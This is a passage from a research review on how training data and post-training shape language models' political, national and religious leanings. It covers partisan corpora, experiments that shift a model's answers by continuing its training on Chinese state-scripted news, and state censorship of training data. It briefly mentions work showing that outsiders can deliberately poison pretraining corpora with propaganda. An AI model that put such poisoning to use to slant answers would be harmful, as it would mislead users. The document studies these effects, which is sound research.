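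A change in the strength of a corpus's stance can also matter a lot for a base model, which tends to reproduce the proportions in its training data. RefinedWeb's stance of −0.49 on free markets means that 74% of the documents with a view oppose them. If the stance were half as strong, 62% would. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents can change considerably even between corpora from the same laboratory. The Allen Institute's corpus for OLMo 2 had 2.75 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.77 in its later corpus, Dolma 3.

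### Models, corpora and the public on 32 court cases

A broader set of questions makes it easier to tell a general political lean from agreement on particular issues. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and bans on religious gatherings during the pandemic. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. The researchers put the same questions to eight tuned models, 30 times each, and searched five corpora for documents on each case. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5.

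Across cases, the answers of two tuned versions of the first OLMo model correlated with the stance of their pretraining corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. At the higher correlation, the corpus's stance accounts for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers. Both versions matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the general public, Democrats, Republicans or the court.

The comparison with Democrats matters because, if OLMo simply leaned left, its answers should have tracked those of Democrats at least as well as those in its corpus. Xu and colleagues therefore have better evidence than Ceron and colleagues that models' answers match their corpora on particular issues. The result did not hold for every model. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with the RedPajama corpus and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. T0's answers correlated significantly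 only with those of the general public, and those of the multilingual model BLOOMZ matched none of the corpora linked to it.

The match was also not specific to a model's own training text. GPT-4o and Gemma, whose corpora are secret, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR. Their developers may have used similar web text. Alternatively, Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents and was one of the eight models tested, may rate political arguments much as other assistants do. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's, so they could still contain a bias that the other models share.

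Only the two OLMo models were trained on exactly the corpus Xu and colleagues searched. All eight models had also been post-trained, so their answers can't show what a base model would have said. The team looked for a correlation with OLMo's post-training data and found none, but only 15 of the cases had relevant documents in one post-training dataset and only 10 in the other, too few to rule out an effect.

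### Training on partisan text

Correlations like these can't show that political text changes a model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this by varying the training text. They continued pretraining copies of two small models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), with each copy trained on one of six collections. Each collection contained either news articles or Reddit posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, with hateful material removed.

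The team measured the result with the Political Compass, a popular online test with 62 statements. It gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 for the left or liberal extreme to 10 for the right or conservative one. Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, with Reddit posts moving RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news articles by 0.64. Adding more partisan text, or repeating it more often, did not push the model to the extremes.

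Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech hardly changed, but the models made errors on different groups. The model trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 on hate against Black people and 86.2 on hate against white people, while the model trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. The pattern was not uniform, since the right-wing Reddit model scored lowest of the four partisan models on hate against men. For misinformation, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 86.0% after training on right-wing Reddit posts, and the partisan models were generally more likely to flag false claims from the other side's media.

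Because every copy started from the same model, this is much better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. But the models are small and long out of date. The partisan text also came last, which may give it more influence than if it had been mixed in throughout pretraining. And the Political Compass is a poor test. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) criticises its loaded statements and lack of documentation. Compared with questions from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, the Political Compass exaggerated some models' political lean.

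Newer work has mostly changed the tuning data, except for an experiment with state-controlled news covered in the next section. In *PoliTune* (2024), fine-tuning on right-leaning examples moved Mistral 7B to the right. Ceron and colleagues cite other tuning experiments that made models slightly less left-leaning. These results show that a modest amount of political text can move a finished model, but not how much of the usual lean comes from the much larger and less partisan mix in pretraining. Measuring that would require comparing models pretrained on corpora with different left-right balances.

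### The case that post-training creates the lean

Several studies find little or no political lean in base models and a clear one after tuning. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked base and tuned versions of three models 46 policy questions from a large US survey. They placed the answers on a scale where self-described strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in 2022. The tuned models clustered around −2.75. Tuning moved Qwen 2.5 left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0.

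Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that alignment, rather than pretraining data, is the main source of the partisan pattern. Their results for Llama 3.1 70B fit this conclusion less well. On the 2022 questions, its base version scored −1.73, which is between weak and strong Democrats and more than 60% as far from zero as the tuned version's score. On the 2024 questions, the base version was closer to the centre.

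*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes the same argument about favouritism between countries. Bladon and Bent described disputes between two countries to seven pairs of base and tuned models and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Qwen 2.5's base model was close to neutral towards China. After its Chinese developer, Alibaba, tuned it, the model's odds of choosing China were about 18 to 1. The base model put almost all its probability on the two permitted answers, so it seems to have understood the format.

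The other models give weaker support. Tuning moved six of the seven in the direction associated with their developer's country, with Western models shifting away from China and most of the Chinese ones towards it. A split at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, although a test that also counted the size of the shifts was significant. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Some of the base models that Bladon and Bent call near-neutral were not especially neutral, since the lowest score in that group corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Favouring a country is also different from leaning left, so a company might create one in post-training without the other.

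### What a neutral score from a base model means

Much of the case for post-training depends on base models having no lean, but a model can also score near the centre because it fails the test. A model that answered "support" to every question would do so if the questions included both liberal and conservative policies. Aldahoul and colleagues found that three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which a habit of saying "support" might also produce. They checked that these models gave mostly the same answers when the order of the options changed, and they excluded a fourth that failed completely. This check rules out a habit of choosing the first option, but not a habit of saying "support".

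The prompt also told the models to pretend to be a US voter. A base model that does this well should answer like American voters, whose average is near the centre, even if its training corpus had more left-leaning essays than right-leaning ones. A tuned model given the same prompt may answer more like an assistant.

Faulborn and colleagues show that the scores can depend heavily on how the questions are introduced. Across ten introductions, their base models averaged about zero, while tuned versions from the same three families leaned left. But the base version of Llama 2 7B averaged close to zero because very different answers cancelled out. It looked moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when told "Please respond to the provided statement."

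*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) also found no average lean in base models, but their answers were often incoherent. The paper raises the possibility that a lean from pretraining becomes visible only after tuning, even if the tuning is politically neutral. The mixture of writers described earlier shows how this could happen. In Dolma 3, about 64% of the documents that take a side lean left. Suppose tuning teaches the model a careful, professional style that is three times as common in left-leaning documents as in right-leaning ones. The left share would then rise to 84%, although the tuning data had no political content. The threefold difference is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one.

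Some base models lean politically. In tests by Ceron and colleagues, the Olmo 3 base model took the same sides as its tuned versions, but less firmly. However, Olmo 3's midtraining included text written by post-trained assistants, so some of its lean could come from other companies' post-training. Falcon 2 is a better test because RefinedWeb, which it was trained on, dates from 2023 and probably contains little chatbot text. Falcon 2 had statistically significant stances on six of the eight policies, and these generally matched the pattern in the other models. Pythia's corpus predates ChatGPT, but Pythia gave many invalid answers and had no significant stance on four of the policies.

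Post-training could still add to an existing lean. The Olmo 3 tuning data has a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining corpora, but the ones it has lean left much more heavily. Reward models, which developers use to score answers during reinforcement learning, may also contribute. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to matching right-leaning ones, and that the gap was wider in larger models. But a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so its lean may come partly from web text.

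Post-training therefore seems to account for much of the strength and consistency of the lean in finished assistants. Whether it also creates the direction is less clear, given the results for Falcon 2 and Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers could separate the effects of the corpus and post-training by pretraining one model on a left-leaning corpus and another on a right-leaning one, then giving both the same politically neutral tuning. If both ended up equally far left, the corpus would have little effect on the lean.

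## State-controlled news in the training data

State-run news outlets rarely charge readers, so crawlers can collect their articles freely, while many independent newspapers block crawlers. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that government control of the press already affects how chatbots answer political questions, even when the government has no power over the company that makes the chatbot. They support this with six studies, one that changes a model's training text and five that examine a corpus or finished assistants.

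### Chinese state news in a public corpus

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of Chinese articles, which they call "state-coordinated media". The first has 530,694 newspaper articles that some of the same researchers had earlier traced to scripts written by the central authorities. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The team looked for passages from both collections in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl.

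To detect copying, they counted every run of five words in each pair of documents and calculated the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times run i occurs in the first and second documents. The similarity is 0 if the documents share no runs and 1 if they are identical. The team counted a pair as a match if its similarity was 0.2 or higher. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved one document copying the other or both copying a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

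This test matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was about the same among documents that mentioned football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions. The higher rates matter more for a model's answers, because its answer to a question about a Party congress depends more on sources that write about Party congresses. State-coordinated text could therefore strongly influence what a model writes about Chinese politics, even though it makes up under 2% of the Chinese documents.

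These figures are shares of documents, and the share of the text may be smaller. If a complete scripted article makes up a fraction f of a page, and no run of words repeats, the similarity is √f, so an article that fills 4% of a page is enough for a match. The research assistants found that many of the matched pages combined unrelated items. However, the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes, and the match rate was higher when the team used 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news.

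The matched documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but the team counted the two differently. They identified state-coordinated text by its wording, wherever it appeared, and Wikipedia text by its web address, which misses copies on other sites. When they searched for the wording of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way, 0.13% of the corpus matched, and the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

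Companies might remove such text before training, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had seen it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each, and measured how closely the models reproduced the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus. Ease of guessing doesn't explain this result, because only 6.5% of the state phrases' openings had a single possible ending in CulturaX, compared with 44% for the ordinary phrases. The models had therefore probably seen this wording in training, though the test can't show how often or on which sites.

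### How the text spreads

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches supplied about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matching documents, although some documents had no usable web address. Those ten include Xinhua, a news site owned by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, the sites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction.

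Waight and colleagues describe two main routes by which state-controlled text enters training data. In the first, the authorities require newspapers to print scripted articles, which crawlers collect from the newspapers' websites. The second, which the team thinks is more common, is the spread of standard official wording. Writers who cover a sensitive subject often use the approved phrases, so a page can share long passages with a scripted article about a different event. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

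This makes the text hard to filter out. A blocklist of every known Chinese government and news site would leave about 88% of the matches in the corpus. Deduplication wouldn't remove most of them either, because they usually share only passages with the scripted articles. CulturaX had already been deduplicated when the team searched it.

State-controlled news can spread into training data without any plan to influence language models. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight's team write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models this way, though they expect attempts in the future. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can deliberately place text in pretraining corpora.

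### Training a model on scripted news

To find out what this text does to a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- random web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing any page that resembled state-coordinated media.

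The researchers saved a checkpoint of each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then gave every checkpoint the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions with answers, nearly all in English, so that it could respond to questions. They asked each checkpoint 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a copy of Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China.

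If the added text had no effect, the newly trained model should win half of these comparisons. After 6,400 scripted examples, it won almost 80%. An example contained at most 512 tokens, so this took no more than 3.3 million tokens. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The answers to one question, after 64,000 examples, show how large the differences could be:

| Added text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
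|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country |
| Other state-controlled news | No, China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Random web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |

The four models differed less when asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just. All of them answered yes in some form, although the model trained on other state-controlled news added several criticisms.

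Training on random web pages shows how much of the change comes from any extra training in Chinese. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so more of it could change the answers by making the model more fluent or by drawing its answers less from English sources. Training on the matched newspaper articles shows whether ordinary coverage of similar subjects has the same effect as scripted coverage. Scripted news had the largest effect, so neither the extra Chinese nor the subject matter accounts for all of it.

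The 80% figure therefore overstates the effect of scripting alone. The gap between scripted news and the comparison sets is a better measure of that effect, but it probably understates the effect of state control as a whole, because the matched articles also came from state-controlled newspapers and the random web pages were mostly written under censorship. The experiment has no Chinese text from a free press, so it can't separate state influence from the opinions Chinese writers would have expressed without it. The topic matching was also loose, with categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have covered more flattering events.

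The percentage of wins measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. When GPT-4o instead judged each answer on its own, scripted news still had the largest effect. The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions, but not for variation between repeated training runs.

Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained on little Chinese text. Its training data probably included almost no Chinese state media, so the researchers could observe the effect of adding some. But that lack of Chinese text may also have made the model unusually easy to influence. The team repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

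Neither version closely resembles commercial pretraining. The scripted articles came in a concentrated block at the end, which may have given them extra influence, as with the partisan text that Feng and colleagues used. In CulturaX, state-coordinated passages are spread among many more other pages. The researchers also updated the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When they translated the post-training instructions into Chinese, the effect of all three sets shrank. A company that tunes its model thoroughly in Chinese might therefore see a smaller effect than this experiment suggests.

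The model trained on scripted news also became more favourable to China when asked in traditional Chinese characters or Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. These writing systems share tokens with the simplified characters of the training articles. English answers changed less. If commercial models learn from Chinese state media in a similar way, they should be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English.

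### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

The team first tested this prediction on GPT-3.5. They asked it the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, which is close to chance.

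Using language models as judges then extended the comparison to more systems and questions. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company. Several models also wrote more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. These differences between countries fit the tone of Chinese state media better than they fit a general tendency to be polite in Chinese.

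The pattern was the same for questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Only 30% of the political queries to ChatGPT sought information or opinions. Half asked for text for school essays or work tasks, so a slant could also reach people who read that text.

The tested models were versions from 2023 and 2024. The researchers have since repeated the tests on newer models, and Good Authority reports that the findings held.

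Scripted news is only one possible cause of a difference between a model's answers in different languages. A Chinese prompt makes the model draw more on everything written in Chinese, including text by people who sincerely support their government. Censorship would also produce a gap by removing criticism, even if the state published nothing itself. In the Llama experiment, random web pages also made the answers more favourable, so at least part of the gap probably comes from Chinese web text in general.

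Post-training could also contribute. Bladon and Bent found that it moved Western models away from China. If companies tune mostly in English, post-training may change English answers more than Chinese ones and widen the gap between them. Asking base models the same questions in both languages would help test this, but the team's audits covered only finished commercial systems.

A company's choices can affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and judged R1's answers more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from DeepSeek's pretraining data or its post-training.

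### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the news affects training data, the effect should also appear outside China. The team selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so that each country's media would dominate the text in its language. They asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

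The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when asked in the national language rather than in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. Good Authority reports that a later test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries found the same relationship.

Countries with little press freedom may also be poorer or have less text online, and a model that is weak in a language might give blander answers in it. The researchers addressed part of this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear, so a general tendency to write positively in certain languages doesn't explain the result. But the correlation still doesn't distinguish the effect of state media from that of censorship, self-censorship or real public support, all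 of which could make text about the home government more favourable.

The same mechanism can work without propaganda. In a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities also influence what models say in their country's language, especially when few people outside the country speak it.

### State media in smaller languages

A country's own outlets can make up much more of a corpus when the language has little other text online. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured this in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. (This Li is the first author of neither *DataComp-LM* nor the 4chan experiments.) They matched web addresses against a database of state media and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. The database includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as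 outlets that a government controls. Multiplying their figures for each language gives the last column:

| Language | All state media, share of pages | Controlled outlets, share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |
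| Kazakh | 5.3% | 3.6% |

A state-controlled outlet may be run by a foreign government rather than the government of the people who speak its language. The database puts the US Agency for Global Media, whose services include Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe, in this category. Some of the state-controlled pages in a language such as Uyghur could therefore come from American broadcasters that criticise the Chinese government.

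For Chinese, Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.2% of pages, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, whereas Waight and colleagues looked for copied text anywhere. Only 12% of the matches Waight and colleagues found were on known government and news sites, and those matches also make up about 0.2% of the corpus. The close agreement is partly luck, since the corpora and the lists of sites differ. But it suggests that counting only pages on the outlets' own sites could greatly understate the reach of state news in other languages, at least where other sites copy it as often as they do in China.

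In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly because pages from independent outlets became rarer. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all pages to 0.01%, while controlled ones rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, which independent outlets did much more often. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, so the American agency counts as controlled throughout. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

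Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreigners. The team found 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The counts in the countries' own languages were much closer, at 31,000 and 17,951. The Russian articles describe Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones describe it as annexed. English training data that included these articles would contain the Russian state's version far more often than the Ukrainian state's, though private news organisations publish much more English text than either country's state-controlled outlets.

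Li and colleagues gave already trained models state media articles to consult while answering questions about disputed territories. With a country's own English-language articles, the answers differed more between languages, depending on whose claim the articles supported. This shows that models can adopt a state's position from text they are given. The study did not train any models on state media, so it did not test whether they also learn such positions in pretraining.

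### Filtering ordered by a state

Governments can also influence a model by deciding what developers must leave out of its training data, most clearly in China. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe rules from August 2023 that require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values". They cite press reports that Chinese companies begin by filtering "problematic" information from their training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text the authorities consider safe for training.

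China's official standards now cover training data in more detail. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the text of a national safety standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. CSET also translated a 2024 draft of a separate standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data. The draft's definition of safety includes preventing physical harm and disinformation, but also censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly.

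An earlier draft rule required developers to blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Under that rule, if 6% of a newspaper's articles contained forbidden criticism of the Party, a developer would have to drop the whole newspaper, including its sport and science pages. How strictly companies follow the rules is uncertain. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese companies are competing to release new models quickly.

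Ball and Hackemann argue that filtering pretraining data changes a model more fundamentally than post-training does, because the model never learns the missing information. They also argue, citing Waight and colleagues, that state censorship of public text affects foreign developers who train on it. That study measured how favourable the models' answers were, but did not test whether missing text had left the models without information about forbidden subjects. A Chinese chatbot that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre may have been trained on text about it and then learned in post-training to refuse.

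States can also order the removal of another state's propaganda from training data. The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen, a base model with 30 billion parameters, for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report that they removed websites banned under European Union sanctions, including Russian state outlets, and describe this as a legal obligation.

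Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, as one would expect if state wording spreads to ordinary sites. They therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics by vocabulary and dropped the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This second step was the company's own choice and removed about 5% of the Russian documents. They argue that text on these subjects is likely to be one-sided because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war and restricts what people can publish about LGBT rights.

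Filtering by topic avoids judging each document's opinion, but it removes writing by Russians who oppose the war along with writing by those who support it. The model may then learn about the filtered topics mainly from other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They did not test the model for political bias, and training a second model without the filter would have cost too much. It is therefore unknown whether the filtering made the model's answers less favourable to the Russian government.

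## Religious text and moral judgement

In many of the world's smaller languages, most of the available web text comes from Bible sites. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that in about 70% of the dataset's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. A base model that learns one of these languages from the web therefore learns it largely from scripture and missionary writing. Language researchers have also long used the Bible, but mostly for purposes other than training language models. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) examined 88 papers that used it, of which 20 were about machine translation and five were about language modelling or pretraining.

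### Scripture, devotional writing and text by outsiders

No one appears to have published a figure for religion's share of a large English corpus. The Washington Post analysed the roughly 15 million websites in C4 in 2023, but a count of websites can't separate scripture, devotional writing by believers, and text that other people write about a religion. Even the "Bible" sites in FineWeb-2 vary, with some, such as ebible.org, offering translations of scripture, while jw.org publishes the Jehovah's Witnesses' own teaching. The FineWeb-2 team found these sites by looking for domains that recur across many languages, a method that would probably miss a site serving one local faith.

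*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) sorted an Arabic web corpus into 26 subjects and found that 8.5% of it fell under "sensitive subjects". The paper attributes this to religious and political content together, so religion's own share is unknown.

What a model writes about a religion's followers may depend most on text by outsiders, much of which has little to do with belief. Penedo and colleagues measured how strongly other words are associated with the names of religious groups in FineWeb. The word "singles" scored 0.110 with "Jewish", 0.085 with "Buddhist" and 0.065 with "Muslim", but only 0.002 with "atheist". "Personals", "chat" and "meet" show a similar pattern, so a fair amount of the text that names these groups apparently comes from dating sites. A prompt about two Muslims walking into a building resembles news reports and jokes more than the Quran, so adding copies of the Quran to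 the training data would probably do little to change how a model continues it.

### What models write about different faiths

In the best-known early result, Abid and colleagues found in 2021 that 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims mentioned terrorism, assault or other violence, compared with 5% to 15% for Jews, Christians, Buddhists and others (cited in Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, 2026). OpenAI had not tuned the original GPT-3 on human feedback, so this association came from its pretraining text.

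More recent base models also treat faiths differently. In the test described earlier, in which models continue the opening of a Wikipedia sentence, Weeber and colleagues scored how favourable the continuations were for each faith relative to Christianity. Averaging their figures over five base models and the tuned versions of the same five gives:

| Subject of the sentence | Base models | Tuned models |
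|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Hinduism | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Judaism | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Islam | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Atheism | −0.77 | −0.91 |

The order is the same before and after tuning, which suggests that it comes mostly from pretraining. Two of the five base models scored significantly lower on Islam than on Christianity, and none of the tuned models did. The very low score for atheism may partly reflect vocabulary, since an article on atheism needs words like "rejection" and "denial", which a scoring program could count as hostile.

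Two studies from 2026 look at the advice that finished assistants give. Israelsen and colleagues had 20 models respond to a user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, and GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). With J as the average rating for joining a religion and L as the average for leaving it,

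preference = J − L

On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism most, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least. But the models disagreed a lot. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. A preference isn't necessarily a prejudice, because some religions don't accept converts and a helpful answer might mention that.

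In the second study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models leave religion out of their answers. They asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, respondents on average thought religion would "maybe" come up in an answer to such questions.

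This gap results partly from the study's design. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and models' answers differed most. The survey told people they would read "ethical, moral or religious questions", which may have made them think of religion. It also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, not about a chatbot. The paper also contradicts itself on where religion comes up most. In the abstract, it is abstract questions about death and meaning, while in one results section it is grief and happiness.

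Both studies tested only tuned models, so they can't identify pretraining as the cause. An assistant trained to recommend therapists and avoid preaching would rarely mention religion, however much scripture its pretraining data contained. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training plays a crucial role, because they doubt that raw pretraining data alone would produce such different patterns across models. That is plausible, but companies also select and filter their pretraining text differently.

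The evidence that tuning can create religious asymmetries is clearer. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to adopt a religious identity and name the emotion they would feel in various situations. Llama 2 13B refused 56% of the time as a Jew and 32% as a Muslim, but almost never as a non-religious person. Developers teach refusal in post-training, so these differences probably came from safety tuning. Every model also tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, a stereotype that more likely comes from text about Buddhism.

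### Further training on scripture

*Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of the effect of religious text. The researchers continued pretraining separate copies of GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, each on a single scripture. They showed each copy four labelled examples and asked it to detect hate speech against religious groups. They scored the copies by F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

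| Scripture added | Overall F1 | F1 on hate against that scripture's faith | F1 on the same hate after training on the Vedas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | – | – |
| Pali canon | 54.4 | 36.4 (Buddhism) | 41.7 |
| Quran | 56.9 | 56.3 (Islam) | 66.6 |
| Tanakh | 59.9 | 60.2 (Judaism) | 69.5 |
| Bible | 62.4 | 43.7 (Christianity) | 45.4 |
| Vedas | 67.1 | 43.1 (Hinduism) | 43.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that spiritual content can improve a model's performance on such tasks. The last two columns make this doubtful. If a scripture taught the model to recognise contempt for that scripture's faith, the Quran should have helped it most to recognise hatred of Muslims, but the Hindu Vedas helped much more.

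A simpler explanation is that further training made the copies more likely to answer "hate speech". A classifier that flags every post has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of posts that are hateful. If half the posts were hateful, it would score 66.7 out of 100, almost the same as the best copy. Liu and colleagues compared the copies only with the original GPT-2, so the gain could also come from further training itself, whatever the text.

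The experiment also doesn't show whether scripture made the model more religious. Liu and colleagues gave religious questionnaires to other models, and most scored as somewhat or highly religious. For the retrained copies, they report results on hate speech detection instead.

### Five moral concerns inside base models

Moral judgement is broader than religion, and there is better evidence about what base models learn of it. Yu and colleagues studied seven base models and their tuned versions using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They tested the directions described earlier, one for each concern, on human-labelled Reddit posts. In all 35 combinations of base model and concern, posts about the concern lay further along its direction than comparison posts did.

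The separation was sometimes slight. In the weakest cases, a random post about the concern scored above a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yu and colleagues also measured each case at the model layer that separated the posts best, which inflates the result. Authority was the most distinct concern and loyalty the least.

The effect of tuning on these distinctions varied by model. It made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it made all five concerns less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B and changed Llama 3.1 70B little. In some layers of the base models, posts about a concern fell on the wrong side of the comparison posts. Tuning reduced the share of such layers from 33% to 4% in the smaller Llama model and from 25% to 3% in the larger one. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rearranges moral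 distinctions the model already has, which fits their results well.

They also present the results as support for the view that human morality has several separate foundations instead of a single concern with harm. This is less convincing because they built the five directions from five sets of short scenarios, and scenarios about soldiers, judges and corpses differ in vocabulary as well as in moral content. The differences in vocabulary alone might be enough to separate the directions.

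When the team pushed the activations along a direction, the models' questionnaire answers gave more weight to the concern associated with it, so the directions influence answers. But only answers given without pushing can show which concerns a model favours.

### Tracing moral answers to documents

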